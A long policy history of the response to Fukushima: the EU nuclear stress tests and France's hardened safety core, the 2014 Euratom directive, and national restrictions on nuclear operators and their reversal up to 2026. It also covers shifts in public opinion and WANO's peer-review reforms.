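France kept its reactors, but its nuclear regulator, ASN, ordered one of the most ambitious upgrade programmes in Europe. The main requirement was a "hardened safety core" at each plant, a limited set of equipment and emergency arrangements that must keep working in conditions much worse than the plant was designed to withstand. It is meant to prevent or slow a severe accident, limit large releases of radioactivity and let staff stay in control of the emergency.

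For a hardened core, operators choose a few things that must survive an extreme event, rather than strengthening everything in the plant. Similar systems in other countries are built in bunkers, which may contain a diesel generator with its own fuel, pumps with their own water supply, and separate instruments and controls. None of this depends on the plant's ordinary safety systems, so the same flood or earthquake is less likely to disable both. The bunkered systems that the stress tests examined could run for at least 24 hours. The hardened core also adds trained staff and procedures for extreme events.

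If a disaster lasts for days, equipment at the plant can keep it safe for only part of that time. France therefore also planned a Rapid Action Force, with a central store of emergency equipment that several plants could share. Germany, Switzerland and Britain already had shared stores, and Spain was planning one. Sharing costs less than buying a full set for every site, but it only works if crews can reach a plant when the roads around it are damaged. The reviewers wanted shared equipment kept where it would survive widespread devastation and could reach a plant quickly.

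The peer reviewers welcomed the French programme but criticised some of the calculations behind it. France based its flood protection on a flood expected once in 1,000 years, plus a safety margin. The French authorities replied that, except in small river basins, nobody could reliably calculate a 10,000-year flood. The reviewers asked France to compare its method with those of other countries. They also recommended that it estimate the probability of earthquakes of different strengths, which it had done for only three plants. These estimates matter because the hardened core can only withstand floods and earthquakes up to the severity its designers assumed.

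Many reviewers also thought the hardened core needed more study before becoming a European standard. But when regulators examined one another's action plans in 2013, they judged France's plan thorough and its content and deadlines ambitious, according to ASN's *ENSREG and the European Commission adopt the NPP stress tests follow-up report*.

If France's share of the cost matched its share of the reactors, the Commission's estimate implies more than 3 to 8 billion euros for the French programme. Many of the reactors that Germany closed already had bunkered backup systems as standard, while French operators kept their plants and had to add similar protection.

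### What the tests left out

Environmental groups were not satisfied. Greenpeace's briefing *Nuclear Stress Tests: Flaws, blind spots and complacency* (2012) criticised the exercise and several individual plants. It opened by quoting the EU's energy commissioner, Günther Oettinger, who had told Der Spiegel that investment could reduce the risk but "never completely eliminate it". A month earlier, Wenisch and Becker (2012) had published *Critical Review of the EU Stress Test performed on Nuclear Power Plants*, a study of more than 100 pages that Greenpeace had commissioned.

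One objection to the stress tests is that the reviewers saw little of the plants. In March 2012 they visited sites with 43 reactors, about 30 percent of those in operation. For the rest, they relied on reports by national regulators, which were based on the operators' own reports. ENSREG admitted that the exercise could not thoroughly verify a plant's safety or replace the work of national regulators, who had inspected every operating plant in the EU after Fukushima. The teams visited eight more sites in September 2012, partly to reassure neighbouring countries about plants near their borders. According to the trade outlet NS Energy, these included Cattenom, Chooz and Fessenheim in France and Temelín in the Czech Republic.

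People at a public meeting in Brussels in January 2012 questioned whether the reviewers were independent. Most of the reviewers were regulators, and a regulator who finds a serious fault abroad may have to explain why it went unnoticed at home. The organisers had tried to guard against this by including experts from countries without nuclear power and giving one such country, Austria, a seat on the board in charge of the review. That made it harder to hide a problem, but the reviewers still had only the operators' calculations to work with.

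The Commission conceded that neither the stress tests nor the security group had answered every question about aircraft crashes. It argued that a crash would endanger the fuel largely by cutting off power and cooling, which the tests did examine. That argument is reasonable for damage to cables and pumps, but it does not address an aircraft breaking through the reactor building.

The tests also did not examine ageing, although many European reactors were decades old. A calculation of how well a plant would survive an earthquake can be wrong if the plant's pipes and concrete are in worse condition than it assumes. The Commission cited investigations at the Doel 3 reactor in Belgium as evidence that operators need to keep checking the state of their plants with the latest techniques. It asked regulators to consider ageing in future reviews, but European countries did not organise a joint review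 of the subject until 2017.

Greenpeace's methods were also open to criticism. NS Energy pointed out that a Greenpeace report of April 2013 covered only 13 of Europe's 145 reactors and did not make clear why Greenpeace had chosen them. Most of the report's findings concerned individual plants and were hard to apply to others.

### The directive of 2014

The EU's 2009 directive on nuclear safety contained little more than general principles. It did not require common technical standards, and its rules on regulators' independence were so weak that a country could place its regulator inside an economics ministry. Twelve member states missed the July 2011 deadline for writing the directive into national law, and the Commission took legal action against them.

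The European Commission used the stress tests to argue for a stronger law. Its *Impact Assessment*, which accompanied the proposal, compared the inquiries into Three Mile Island and Fukushima and found that many of the same failures had recurred. In both cases, voluntary self-regulation had failed, and owners had not added safety equipment to existing reactors because of the cost. Fukushima mattered particularly because Japan had a reputation for high safety standards, so European governments could not assume that their own reputations meant they were safe from a similar accident.

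The Commission had received 134 replies to a public consultation. More than 90 percent of respondents thought common European rules were important, and 76 percent wanted stronger ones. The nuclear industry supported common rules but was divided over strengthening them. Some companies favoured EU-wide principles for the design and operation of plants, backed by technical criteria. Such support makes sense, because a company that already meets a high standard loses little if its neighbours have to meet it too, and a serious accident at any of their plants could hurt it.

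The EU amended the law in 2014 with Directive 2014/87/Euratom, which, among other changes, made peer review mandatory. The 2012 review had been voluntary and exceptional, but countries now have to examine one safety topic together at least every six years and review one another's results. ENSREG had warned that the 2012 exercise took too many people to repeat often, and a single-topic review is easier to manage. The directive left responsibility for each plant with its operator and national regulator, so the EU still cannot close a reactor.

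The first of these reviews, in 2017 and 2018, examined ageing. It covered nuclear power plants and larger research reactors, and Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine joined in, according to the Council of the EU. The participating countries drew up action plans in 2019 and submitted their last updates at the end of 2023. By then regulators were working on the next topic, fire protection.

### Finishing the work

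Each country had published an action plan for the stress test upgrades by the end of 2012. In April 2013, experts from 21 EU member states and elsewhere met in Brussels for five days to compare the plans, and regulators reviewed them again in 2015. The Commission wanted operators to finish the vast majority of the improvements by 2015.

Some countries took much longer to finish. The Czech Republic updated its plan in 2014, 2018, 2019 and 2022 and issued its final report only in October 2023, according to ENSREG's list of documents. One or two large projects can keep a plan open for years, so a late final report doesn't prove that most of the work was late. ENSREG says countries can update their plans until they have carried out every recommendation, with status reports usually every two years.

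This arrangement works only if countries keep reporting, because otherwise neither their neighbours nor the public can tell whether operators have finished the work or put it off. Greenpeace (2021) examined eleven plants in nine countries and found that some governments had published several updates since 2015 while others had published none. ENSREG published another status report on the national plans in 2023.

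The tests also spread beyond the EU. Armenia, Belarus and Turkey agreed to use the European method on their own timetables, while Russia reassessed its plants with its own method. Ukraine added the findings to its existing programme to modernise its reactors, and the Commission considered a loan to speed up the work. ENSREG was still dealing with the results in March 2026, fifteen years after Fukushima, when its meeting papers included a peer review of Armenia's action plan.

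## 2011 to 2026: which other countries restricted nuclear operators after Fukushima, and why

Outside Japan and Germany, no government permanently closed a working reactor in the months after Fukushima. Switzerland and Italy gave up plans for new reactors, Belgium and Taiwan later closed old ones, and China stopped approving projects for 19 months. The United States ordered its operators to buy emergency equipment, while Britain, Finland and Russia carried on much as before. The countries that chose to abandon nuclear power had all been arguing over it long before 2011. By December 2026 Belgium and Italy had repealed their restrictions and Taiwan was preparing to restart a plant, but Switzerland still banned new reactors.

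| Country | Decision | Date | Instrument | Effect on operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | No new reactors | 2011, confirmed 2017 | Government decision, then a law and a referendum | Three building plans lost, existing plants spared |
| Italy | No return to nuclear power | June 2011 | Referendum | Plans for new reactors lost |
| Belgium | Phase-out confirmed | Late 2011 | Existing law of 2003 | Five of seven reactors closed between 2022 and 2025 |
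| Taiwan | No licence renewals, unfinished plant sealed | 2011 and 2014 | Government policy | All six working reactors closed by May 2025 |
| China | No new approvals | March 2011 to October 2012 | Order of the State Council, the national government | Delays, and inland sites blocked |
| United States | More emergency equipment | March 2012 | Regulator's orders | About $4 billion in costs, no closures |
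| France | Smaller nuclear share | 2015 | Law | Two reactors closed in 2020 |
| South Korea | No new projects | 2017 | Presidential policy | Projects halted, one reactor closed early |
| Britain, Finland, Russia | Carry on | 2011 | Safety reviews | Upgrades only |

### Switzerland and Italy give up new reactors

The Swiss government suspended three applications for new reactors three days after the earthquake. In May 2011 it decided not to replace the country's five existing reactors at the end of their lives. Parliament later included a ban on new plants in a wider energy law, which 58 percent of voters approved in May 2017, according to Blick's *Rösti muss zittern*.

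Existing plants faced much lighter restrictions. The law let them operate for as long as they remained safe (Dönmez, 2026, *Swiss parliament backs lifting ban on new nuclear power plants*). In 2016, Swiss voters rejected a Green proposal to close every reactor after 45 years. One plant, Mühleberg, shut in 2019 because its owner, BKW, had decided that further investment in it would be unprofitable.

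Italy had no working reactors in 2011, but Silvio Berlusconi's government was trying to bring nuclear power back. A 2009 law allowed new plants, and Enel, the former state monopoly, was planning at least four of a French design with EDF. Opponents had already secured a referendum on the law before the Fukushima accident. The government suspended its programme that spring and tried to make the vote unnecessary, but Italy's highest appeal court let the referendum go ahead.

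In Italy's referendum of 12 and 13 June 2011, about 94 percent of voters chose to repeal the rules for new nuclear plants. An Italian referendum counts only if more than half the electorate takes part, and about 55 percent did. Fukushima probably helped opponents reach that threshold, but other questions on the ballot also drew voters. Grandi (2026) recalls in *Nucleare* that these covered water privatisation and a law that helped Berlusconi avoid court hearings. Grandi, who campaigns against nuclear power, thinks the defeat began Berlusconi's decline. Enel and EDF had to abandon a business plan, which cost them far less than the 1987 vote had cost Enel.

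### Belgium and Taiwan let their reactors close

Belgium's parliament passed a law to phase out nuclear power in January 2003, eight years before Fukushima. The law covered all seven reactors and would have closed the two oldest, Doel 1 and 2, in 2015, when they turned 40, according to World Nuclear News' *Belgian nuclear power plant negotiations extended* (2026). In 2009 ministers agreed with the operator's French parent, now called Engie, to let the three oldest reactors run until 2025, but the government fell before it could change the law.

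After the accident, the parties forming a new Belgian government confirmed the phase-out. But through amendments in 2013 and 2015, parliament gave the three oldest reactors the extra ten years agreed in 2009, so the operator lost no running time at those reactors compared with that agreement. All three closed in 2025. Doel 3 and Tihange 2 closed in 2022 and 2023, as the 2003 law required. Without Fukushima, the operator might have won longer lives for them too, but inspectors found flaws in both reactor vessels in 2012, so it is hard to say how much the accident harmed the operator.

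Taiwan's state-owned electricity company, Taipower, lost more. In November 2011, two months before an election, President Ma Ying-jeou of the Kuomintang (KMT) announced that Taipower's three working plants would retire when their 40-year licences ran out. He still planned to finish a fourth plant, Lungmen. The anti-nuclear movement, supported by the opposition Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), pressed the government into halting construction and sealing Lungmen in 2014, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan could re-start No. 3 nuclear plant in 2028* (2026). Taipower had spent roughly 280 billion Taiwan dollars (about 9 billion US dollars) on Lungmen and never sold any electricity from it.

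Taiwan's DPP won power in 2016 and promised a "nuclear-free homeland" by 2025. Voters repealed that deadline in a 2018 referendum, but the government went on closing plants as their licences expired. The last reactor, at the Maanshan plant, shut down on 17 May 2025. Nuclear power had supplied 19 percent of Taiwan's electricity in 2011, and fossil fuels replaced much of it. Taipower kept its licences for their full terms but lost the chance to renew them. American owners of similar reactors had routinely renewed theirs for another 20 years.

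### Restrictions that came years later

France kept its reactors after 2011, but François Hollande won the presidency in 2012 on a promise to cut the nuclear share of electricity from about 75 percent to 50 percent by 2025. A 2015 law adopted this target and capped total nuclear capacity, so EDF would have to retire old reactors before it could open a new one. EDF closed the two reactors at Fessenheim in 2020. By then the government had postponed the target to 2035, and in 2023 parliament dropped both the target and the cap.

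South Korea kept building reactors for six years after Fukushima. Moon Jae-in became president in May 2017 and halted plans for new ones, citing Fukushima as a reason. His government also had a working reactor, Wolsong 1, closed before its licence expired. Moon's successor reversed the policy in 2022. Moon could still use the accident to argue for his policy six years later, but it can hardly have been the only cause. A strong earthquake in South Korea in 2016 had also made the danger feel closer.

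### China's pause

China's State Council suspended approvals for new reactors on 16 March 2011 and ordered inspections of all plants, including those under construction. Work continued on the more than two dozen reactors already being built. In October 2012 the government began approving projects again, but only on the coast and under stricter safety standards.

Chinese companies that had prepared inland sites, where river water would cool the reactors, were still waiting to build more than a decade after Fukushima. The loss fell on state-owned companies that had plenty of other work. From 2022 the Chinese government approved about ten new reactors a year, and by then China was building more reactors than any other country.

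### What the United States ordered

American operators kept their licences but had to spend money. In July 2011 a task force at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission found that plants could safely keep running and that a sequence like Fukushima's was unlikely in the United States. It also made a dozen recommendations, and on 12 March 2012 the commission turned the most urgent into three orders:

- Every plant had to be able to keep its fuel cool after an extreme event that caused a station blackout and cut off the normal supply of cooling water.
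- Every plant needed reliable instruments to measure the water level in its spent fuel pools. At Fukushima, nobody had been sure how much water was left.
- The 31 boiling water reactors with containments of the Fukushima type, or a closely related one, needed vents that would work in a blackout.

Before the order on cooling arrived, the industry had already proposed a programme called FLEX (diverse and flexible coping strategies), and some companies had begun buying equipment. FLEX works in three phases. Staff first rely on what the plant already has, such as batteries and steam-driven pumps. Before these run out, staff connect portable pumps and generators stored at the site, which has enough for all its reactors plus one spare set. Heavier equipment then comes from one of two shared depots, in Memphis and Phoenix, which can supply any American plant within 24 hours.

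The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, put the cost of the industry's post-Fukushima improvements at more than $4 billion. With about 100 reactors in operation, that is around $40 million per reactor, near the bottom of the range that the European Commission expected for the stress test upgrades. FLEX is cheap partly because a pump on a trailer costs much less than a bunkered backup system. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objected that people have to move and connect portable equipment during a disaster.

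The commission also turned down some expensive measures. In 2013 it declined to order filters for the vents, although its staff had recommended them. In 2019 it made the requirement for emergency equipment permanent, but voted three to two to drop a proposal requiring plants to protect that equipment against newly calculated flood and earthquake risks.

In February 2012, eleven months after the Fukushima accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, the first such approval since 1978. Its chairman, Gregory Jaczko, cast the only vote against because he first wanted a binding commitment to apply the lessons of Fukushima. American companies closed several reactors over the next few years, mainly because cheap gas had made them unprofitable or repairs cost too much.

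### Who carried on

Britain's chief nuclear inspector reported in 2011 that he saw no reason to restrict the country's plants. That July, parliament approved a policy naming eight sites for new plants, and in 2016 the government signed the contract for Hinkley Point C.

Germany's phase-out disrupted plans to build reactors in Britain, even though the British government wanted more of them. RWE and E.ON had a joint venture to build reactors there, but pulled out in March 2012, partly because of the cost of the phase-out. They sold the venture to the Japanese company Hitachi for about £700 million.

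Finland's parliament had approved two new reactors in 2010 and did not withdraw its approval. The companies built neither, one because its permission expired and the other because its supplier was Russian and Russia had invaded Ukraine. Russia checked its own plants and went on selling reactors abroad. On 15 March 2011, while the Fukushima accident was still getting worse, it signed an agreement to build a plant in Belarus.

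### What happened to public opinion

Support for nuclear power fell in most countries at first. The polling network WIN-Gallup International interviewed more than 34,000 people in 47 countries in March and April 2011. Overall, the share in favour dropped from 57 to 49 percent, and the share against rose from 32 to 43 percent. The pre-accident figures may be inaccurate, because interviewers asked people after the accident to recall what they had thought before it.

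For *How a Nuclear Power Plant Accident Influences Acceptance of Nuclear Power* (2013), Visschers and Siegrist surveyed the same 790 people in Switzerland five months before the Fukushima accident and again directly after it. Acceptance of nuclear power and trust in the people responsible for it both fell. But people who had been more trusting before the accident tended to remain more trusting afterward, and respondents still weighed the benefits of nuclear power against its risks.

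Public opinion on nuclear power barely moved in Britain and the United States. *Public perceptions of climate change and energy futures before and after the Fukushima accident* (Poortinga, Aoyagi and Pidgeon, 2013) compares British and Japanese surveys. Support fell sharply in Japan, while British attitudes stayed fairly stable and may even have become slightly more favourable. Gallup polls in the United States found 57 percent in favour of nuclear power both just before the accident and a year later.

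People's distance from their nearest reactor may have affected their reaction to Fukushima more than their distance from Japan. *How natural disasters can affect environmental concerns, risk aversion, and even politics* (Goebel, Krekel and colleagues, 2015) used surveys that follow the same households in Germany, Switzerland and Britain. Support for the Greens rose across Germany, but in Switzerland and Britain it rose only among people living near a reactor. Operators could take some comfort from the British result. German worries about the environment also eased after the government shut the oldest plants, which gives politicians a reason to act fast.

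Some of the hostility faded over the next 15 years. In June 2026 a survey found that about 55 percent of Italians supported new types of nuclear plant, according to the Los Angeles Times' *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy* (2026). Support was strongest among younger people, who do not remember Chernobyl. The 94 percent of 2011 counted only people who voted, and many supporters of nuclear power had stayed home to keep turnout below the threshold, so the two figures do not show that half the country changed its mind.

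### Why governments reacted differently

*The impact of the Fukushima nuclear accident on European energy policy* (Wittneben, 2012) compared Germany with Britain and suggested several reasons why they responded differently to the accident, including approaching elections, press coverage, trust in renewable energy, a history of protest, and how close people felt to Japan. Comparing these two countries cannot show which reason mattered most, because they differed on nearly all of them, but the record of other countries rules out some explanations.

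An earlier history of conflict over nuclear power best fits the pattern of which countries restricted operators. Italian and Swiss voters had already turned against nuclear power after Chernobyl, and Belgium had passed a phase-out law in 2003. Taiwan's DPP had opposed nuclear power since the 1980s and had briefly stopped work on the Lungmen plant in 2000. None of this was true of China or Russia, and in Britain the main parties agreed on building new plants.

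But a history of conflict over nuclear power was not enough to bring new restrictions. Sweden had voted in 1980 to give up nuclear power, and its parliament had lifted the ban on new reactors by only two votes in 2010. After Fukushima, the Swedish government did not reinstate the ban.

Opponents of nuclear power also did best where there was already a legal way to restrict it. Italy already had a referendum planned, Belgium had already set closing dates in law, and Taiwan's government only had to let licences expire. A Swiss minister could suspend pending applications. Swedish opponents would have had to win a new vote in parliament, and the next election was more than three years away.

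Elections had a less consistent effect. Taiwan and Switzerland both had elections approaching, Switzerland's in October 2011. Finland voted five weeks after the accident, but its new government only agreed to approve no reactors beyond those parliament had already accepted. Hollande's promise shows that an election can bring restrictions even in a country with little support for abandoning nuclear power.

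Dependence on nuclear power affected the timing more than the decision. Belgium got about half its electricity from reactors and Switzerland nearly 40 percent, yet both chose to give them up, while Britain, with about 16 percent, did not. Belgium and Switzerland gave their operators many more years, which also helped the operators politically because it left time for another government to cancel the closures. Kim, Kim and Kim (2013) studied 42 countries in *Effect of the Fukushima nuclear disaster on global public acceptance of nuclear energy* and found that people were more accepting of nuclear power where it supplied more of the electricity, both before and after the accident.

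State ownership did not protect operators. Taiwan's state-owned Taipower lost all its nuclear plants, whereas state-owned companies in China and Russia lost little. American companies, mostly private, also kept running. Ownership did affect who bore the loss. Taiwan's public paid for the Lungmen plant through Taipower, while private owners in Germany could sue.

Distance from Japan explains little about which countries restricted nuclear operators. South Korea and China are close to Japan and mostly kept building, while Germany, Switzerland and Italy imposed restrictions despite being about 9,000 kilometres away. Taiwan is near Japan and did restrict its operator, but it also has frequent earthquakes and an anti-nuclear movement that was already decades old. Countries closer to Chernobyl had not clearly cut back more after that accident either.

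### Belgium and Taiwan change course

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made imported gas scarce and expensive, and governments began to regret closing reactors. In March 2022 Belgium decided to negotiate a ten-year extension for its two newest reactors, Doel 4 and Tihange 3. The minister who led the talks, Tinne Van der Straeten, came from Groen, the Flemish Green party, although the Greens had helped bring about the 2003 phase-out law (ABC Color, *Partidos ecologistas belgas se plantean revisar su histórico rechazo a la energía*, 2026).

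Engie got the Belgian state to take a half share in both reactors and assume responsibility for its nuclear waste, in return for a payment of 15 billion euros from Engie. The reactors can now run until 2035. In May 2025 parliament repealed the phase-out law by a large majority, which removed the closing dates and the ban on new plants. The Greens voted against the repeal, but Groen, the Flemish green party, has since drafted a resolution accepting that nuclear power can have a role if it is safe, affordable and quick to build. Ecolo, the French-speaking green party, is more reluctant.

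The Belgian government now wants more reactors running than Engie, their owner, does. In April 2026 the two began negotiating a state purchase of all seven reactors, including the closed ones, which Engie had to stop dismantling. Officials regard Tihange 1 as one of the best candidates for a restart, according to The Brussels Times' *Belgium set to nationalise Engie's nuclear reactors*. Engie disputes an estimate that decommissioning will cost nearly 3 billion euros more than the 8.7 billion already set aside.

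After planning for closure for two decades, the operator was now under pressure to keep its plants open. By October the prime minister, Bart De Wever, had draft laws ready for a compulsory takeover if the talks failed, according to The Brussels Times' *Bart De Wever threatens to force nationalisation of Belgium's nuclear power plants* (2026). In early November the two sides still disagreed about the price and moved their deadline to 12 December.

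Taiwan's parliament voted to let operators apply to run reactors for another 20 years in the same month that the last reactor closed. In August 2025, Taiwan held a referendum on restarting the Maanshan plant. Of those who voted, 74.2 percent said yes, but the 4.34 million votes in favour were about 660,000 short of the quarter of the electorate needed to pass, according to Focus Taiwan's *Pingtung seeks full safeguards before Maanshan nuclear plant restart* (2026).

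President Lai Ching-te's DPP government changed course even though the referendum had failed. It worried that China could cut off Taiwan's fuel imports in a war, and it expected artificial intelligence to raise demand for electricity. Gas generated 47.8 percent of Taiwan's electricity in 2025, and one American war game suggested that gas reserves would last only ten days under a blockade. War in the Middle East in 2026 then raised Taipower's gas bill, which by the end of August was more than 70 billion Taiwan dollars above its prewar level, according to Liu (2026), in *Taiwan industry seeks nuclear restart and utility relief amid energy costs boom*. Business groups were asking for a faster nuclear restart.

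Taipower applied to restart Maanshan in March 2026, and the regulator approved its initial plan in September. The company still has to inspect the plant, assess its ageing and earthquake resistance, and submit the results for another review. The economics minister has said the plant could restart in 2028 at the earliest, according to World Nuclear News' *Taiwan regulator completes review of restart plan* (2026). Environmental groups expect Taipower's part of the work alone to take two to five years and argue that the law also requires a formal environmental assessment, according to UA.News' *Taiwan regulator approves Maanshan nuclear plant restart plan*. The KMT, whose own government had sealed Lungmen, demanded that Lai apologise for the phase-out, according to Taipei Times' *KMT calls for DPP apology over nuclear power U-turn* (2026).

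### Italy and Switzerland reconsider new plants

Italy's lower house approved a return to nuclear power on 4 June 2026 by 155 votes to 86, and the Senate followed on 23 September by 81 to 51, according to Pagella Politica's *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato* (2026). The law took effect on 15 October and gives the government 12 months to write the rules for licensing, safety and waste. It does not authorise any reactor or choose any site. Ministers hope mainly for small modular reactors, whose parts would be made in factories.

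Italy's national energy plan estimates that nuclear power could meet 11 to 22 percent of demand by 2050, according to *The Return Of Sustainable Nuclear Power* (2026), an analysis by the law firm ADVANT Nctm. Italy still has no permanent store for the waste from the plants it closed after 1987. Opponents want to challenge the law in the Constitutional Court and hold another referendum. Grandi argues that parliament may not bring back what voters have abolished unless political circumstances have changed, and that a parliamentary majority does not prove such a change. A company that invested in Italy now would have to consider that voters have already stopped two nuclear programmes.

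The Swiss parliament voted very narrowly in June 2026 to lift its ban on new plants. Opponents needed 50,000 signatures to force a referendum and collected 131,793. The referendum will take place on 28 February 2027. The Liberals opened their campaign for lifting the ban at the end of November 2026 and warned of electricity shortages in winter, when Switzerland imports up to 12 percent of what it needs, according to cash.ch's *FDP lanciert Ja-Kampagne zum Kernenergiegesetz*. Opponents cite Chernobyl and Fukushima, but they also stress the cost, which they say could reach 43 billion francs for one plant, as cash.ch's *Referendum gegen neue AKWs in der Schweiz eingereicht* reports.

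Swiss electricity companies may not build new plants even if they win the February 2027 vote. Nein zu neuen AKW's *Abstimmung am 28. Februar 2027* (2026) quotes BKW's head of production as saying that new plants are not realistic in Switzerland under present conditions. The group campaigns against new plants, but BKW has no obvious reason to play down a business it might want to enter.

### How long the restrictions lasted

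The table counts from the first decision after Fukushima to the date when a government or parliament lifted the restriction.

| Country | Length of restriction | What operators had by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 19 months | New approvals, but only on the coast |
| South Korea | About 5 years, from 2017 | Halted projects under way again |
| France | About 8 years, from 2015 | No cap, but Fessenheim still closed |
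| Belgium | About 13½ years | Two reactors running, with permission until 2035 |
| Taiwan | About 13½ years | Permission to seek renewals, no reactor running |
| Italy | About 15 years | A law that allows new rules, no plants |
| Switzerland | More than 15½ years so far | Existing plants, and a vote due in February 2027 |

Belgium's phase-out law was 22 years old when parliament repealed it, so Fukushima explains only part of how long it lasted. The American equipment rules have no end date.

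These periods understate some of the losses, because restoring or replacing a plant can take years after a law is repealed. Taipower has concluded that it cannot restart its oldest plant, Jinshan, because the equipment has aged too much since the reactors stopped in 2018 and 2019. Swiss opponents estimate that a new reactor would take at least 20 years to deliver electricity. If they are right, a Swiss company that began after a yes vote in 2027 would open its plant in 2047 at the earliest, 36 years after the government suspended the original applications.

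## 2011 to 2026: how the World Association of Nuclear Operators changed after Fukushima

TEPCO, the owner of Fukushima Daiichi, belonged to the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which had peer-reviewed the plant before the accident. WANO's reviews had been running for two decades, but they did not prevent the plant's three meltdowns. Its members responded by agreeing to more frequent reviews that covered more subjects and graded every plant, and the association more than doubled its staff in four years. But its reviewers still do not judge whether a plant's design is good enough, and outsiders still cannot read their findings. Since 2022 WANO has also had to keep Russian and Ukrainian members in the same association while their countries are at war.

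### What the reviewers had not looked at

Before Fukushima, WANO left the height of a seawall or the position of a generator to the owner and the regulator, and did not ask its reviewers to judge them. In April 2011 WANO's chairman, Laurent Stricker, admitted that the industry had been overconfident, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear safety chief calls for reform* (2011). He said WANO had applied the lessons of earlier accidents to the running of reactors, but not yet to their design.

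TEPCO could have learned about the danger of flooding from other operators. A flood hit the Blayais plant in France in 1999, and European countries then greatly improved their plants' protection against extreme events. The Carnegie Endowment (2012), an American research centre, says Japanese operators knew about this and concludes that TEPCO "could and should have upgraded Fukushima Daiichi". In his talk *Post-Fukushima WANO*, Felgate (2012), then the association's managing director, listed Blayais and a 2004 tsunami at India's Madras plant among the earlier warnings. He thought the industry had not made full use of such experience and asked his audience to discuss whether WANO had failed.

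WANO's official position was that the accident "was not a failure of WANO" but had exposed gaps in its work, according to World Nuclear News' *Moves to strengthen WANO*. That is fair to the reviewers, who had done the job they were given, but it is less convincing as a defence of the association, because the operators who run WANO had decided what the reviews would leave out.

### The first recommendation

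On 17 March 2011, six days after the earthquake, WANO sent every member a report on the accident and asked operators to check that they could cope with a station blackout, or with a fire or flood worse than their plants were designed for. Within two months every plant in the world had replied except Fukushima Daiichi and its neighbour, Fukushima Daini. In June, Stricker said that procedures needed revising at about a third of reactors and that emergency equipment needed to be more reliably available at more than a tenth, according to World Nuclear News' *Cooperation for the post-Fukushima era*.

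This was much faster than the European stress tests, in which operators did not submit their reports until the end of October. WANO could move quickly because it needed no agreement between governments and asked less of each plant. It also relied on operators to describe their own weaknesses, and Stricker made only the totals public.

WANO soon sent out two more reports, on cooling spent fuel and on long losses of alternating-current power. It compared the members' answers, sent the analysis back to them and had its review teams check the results at the plants. Jacques Regaldo, who succeeded Stricker as chairman, said some of the recommendations were mandatory.

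### Twelve reforms

In spring 2011 WANO set up a commission of 14 senior executives under Tom Mitchell of Ontario Power Generation, a Canadian electricity company. It included executives from EnBW in Germany and Electrabel in Belgium, both of which faced a nuclear phase-out at home. WANO's general meeting in Shenzhen, China, approved the commission's recommendations unanimously that October, and WANO turned them into 12 projects. The table gives the main changes, based on progress reports by WANO (2015) and in Nuclear Plant Journal.

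| Subject | Before Fukushima | Afterwards | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant reviews | At least every six years | Every four years, with a follow-up after two | First follow-ups due in 2014 |
| Emergency preparedness | Not covered | Covered in plant reviews | From April 2013 |
| Spent fuel storage | Not covered | Covered in plant reviews | By 2015 |
| Severe accidents | Not covered | Plants assess themselves, with review criteria to follow | By 2018 |
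| Design | Not covered | Reviewers use design information but do not evaluate the design | In stages, over several years |
| Company headquarters | Occasional reviews | A review every six years | Every member reviewed by mid-2018 |
| Grades | None | A rating from 1 (best) to 5 | From September 2014 |
| New reactors | Some reviewed before starting up | All reviewed before starting up | From 2011 |

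Members must now host the four-yearly reviews, and since every commercial operator belongs to WANO, this requirement covers every plant. Reviews by certain other bodies, such as INPO, also count if WANO accepts them as equivalent.

The headquarters reviews matter because a plant manager may have no power to fix a problem caused by the company's budget or staffing. The review teams examine how directors oversee their plants and how the company handles personnel and communications.

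WANO pays special attention to new reactors because many incidents happen in the first months of operation, when an organisation used to building a plant has to learn to run one. The Three Mile Island reactor was almost new when it melted down. By late 2015 WANO had carried out 44 reviews of new reactors, according to Nuclear Engineering International. WANO had opened an office in Hong Kong for this work in 2012 because most new reactors were in that region.

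Two other projects dealt with emergencies. WANO now sends chief executives a short factual report when an event at a plant makes the news, so they can answer questions in their own countries. It sent 15 between 2012 and 2015. It also promised to coordinate requests for outside experts within 72 hours of an accident. The Fukushima units had batteries for only eight hours, so help on that timetable would mostly limit the damage after fuel had begun to melt.

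WANO had planned to finish all twelve projects by its general meeting in October 2015. By then, ten were complete and two were still under way, according to NucNet's *Wano ready to begin multi year effort to expand operations says CEO*. WANO later announced that it had finished the other two, according to World Nuclear News' *WANO reports on post-Fukushima improvements*.

WANO needed many more staff for this work. It grew from 139 people in 2011 to 336 by late 2015, and planned to reach 418 by the end of 2016. Members paid higher fees to fund this growth, but a typical company's subscription was only about 5 percent of what it spent on insurance, according to the World Nuclear Association.

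### How far the reviews cover design

Design was the hardest subject to add, and the reform fell short of what WANO's leaders had first suggested. Stricker (2011), in *Lessons learned, WANO action to improve Nuclear Safety*, proposed that reviews should cover how well a plant's design would withstand extreme natural events, including changes that could reduce the release of radioactivity. Felgate was more cautious that year, saying that a full design review would be outside the scope of a peer review, though teams could ask some design questions, according to World Nuclear News' *Accident mitigation*. By 2013 WANO said it had to be "very thoughtful and selective" about which aspects of design to evaluate, as NS Energy reported.

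In 2018 WANO stressed that it does not evaluate a plant's design or recommend changes to it. Reviewers read about the design beforehand, then check whether the operator is properly managing the features that keep the reactor safe. A team with these instructions at Fukushima Daiichi in 2010 could not have told TEPCO to build a higher seawall, though it could have asked whether staff were ready for a flood.

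This limit makes sense because a small team of visitors cannot check the calculations behind a reactor in a few weeks, and regulators already approve designs. But according to the Carnegie Endowment, Japan's regulator had failed to review TEPCO's flood simulations. If that happened again, WANO's reviewers would still have no mandate to make up for it.

### When a member does not respond

WANO's last resort is still to confront a company's board. In 2011 its leaders promised to be stricter with members that did not participate fully. The World Nuclear Association says that members now face sanctions if they do not comply with the new review schedule, but it does not specify the sanctions.

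The reforms made WANO's criticism harder to dismiss. Since 2014, WANO has given chief executives a numerical rating that compares their plant with others worldwide, which is harder to explain away than a list of recommendations. Its headquarters reviews also put it in regular contact with the people who control spending. But WANO keeps the rating confidential, so the rating cannot put the same financial pressure on owners as INPO's grades do.

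WANO identifies the plants that lag furthest behind and arranges extra experts, staff or advice on procedures for them, under a programme called "plants of focus" that was planned to start in April 2016. This makes sense for a plant that lacks skills or people, but it will do less where the owner understands the problem and does not want to pay for the repair.

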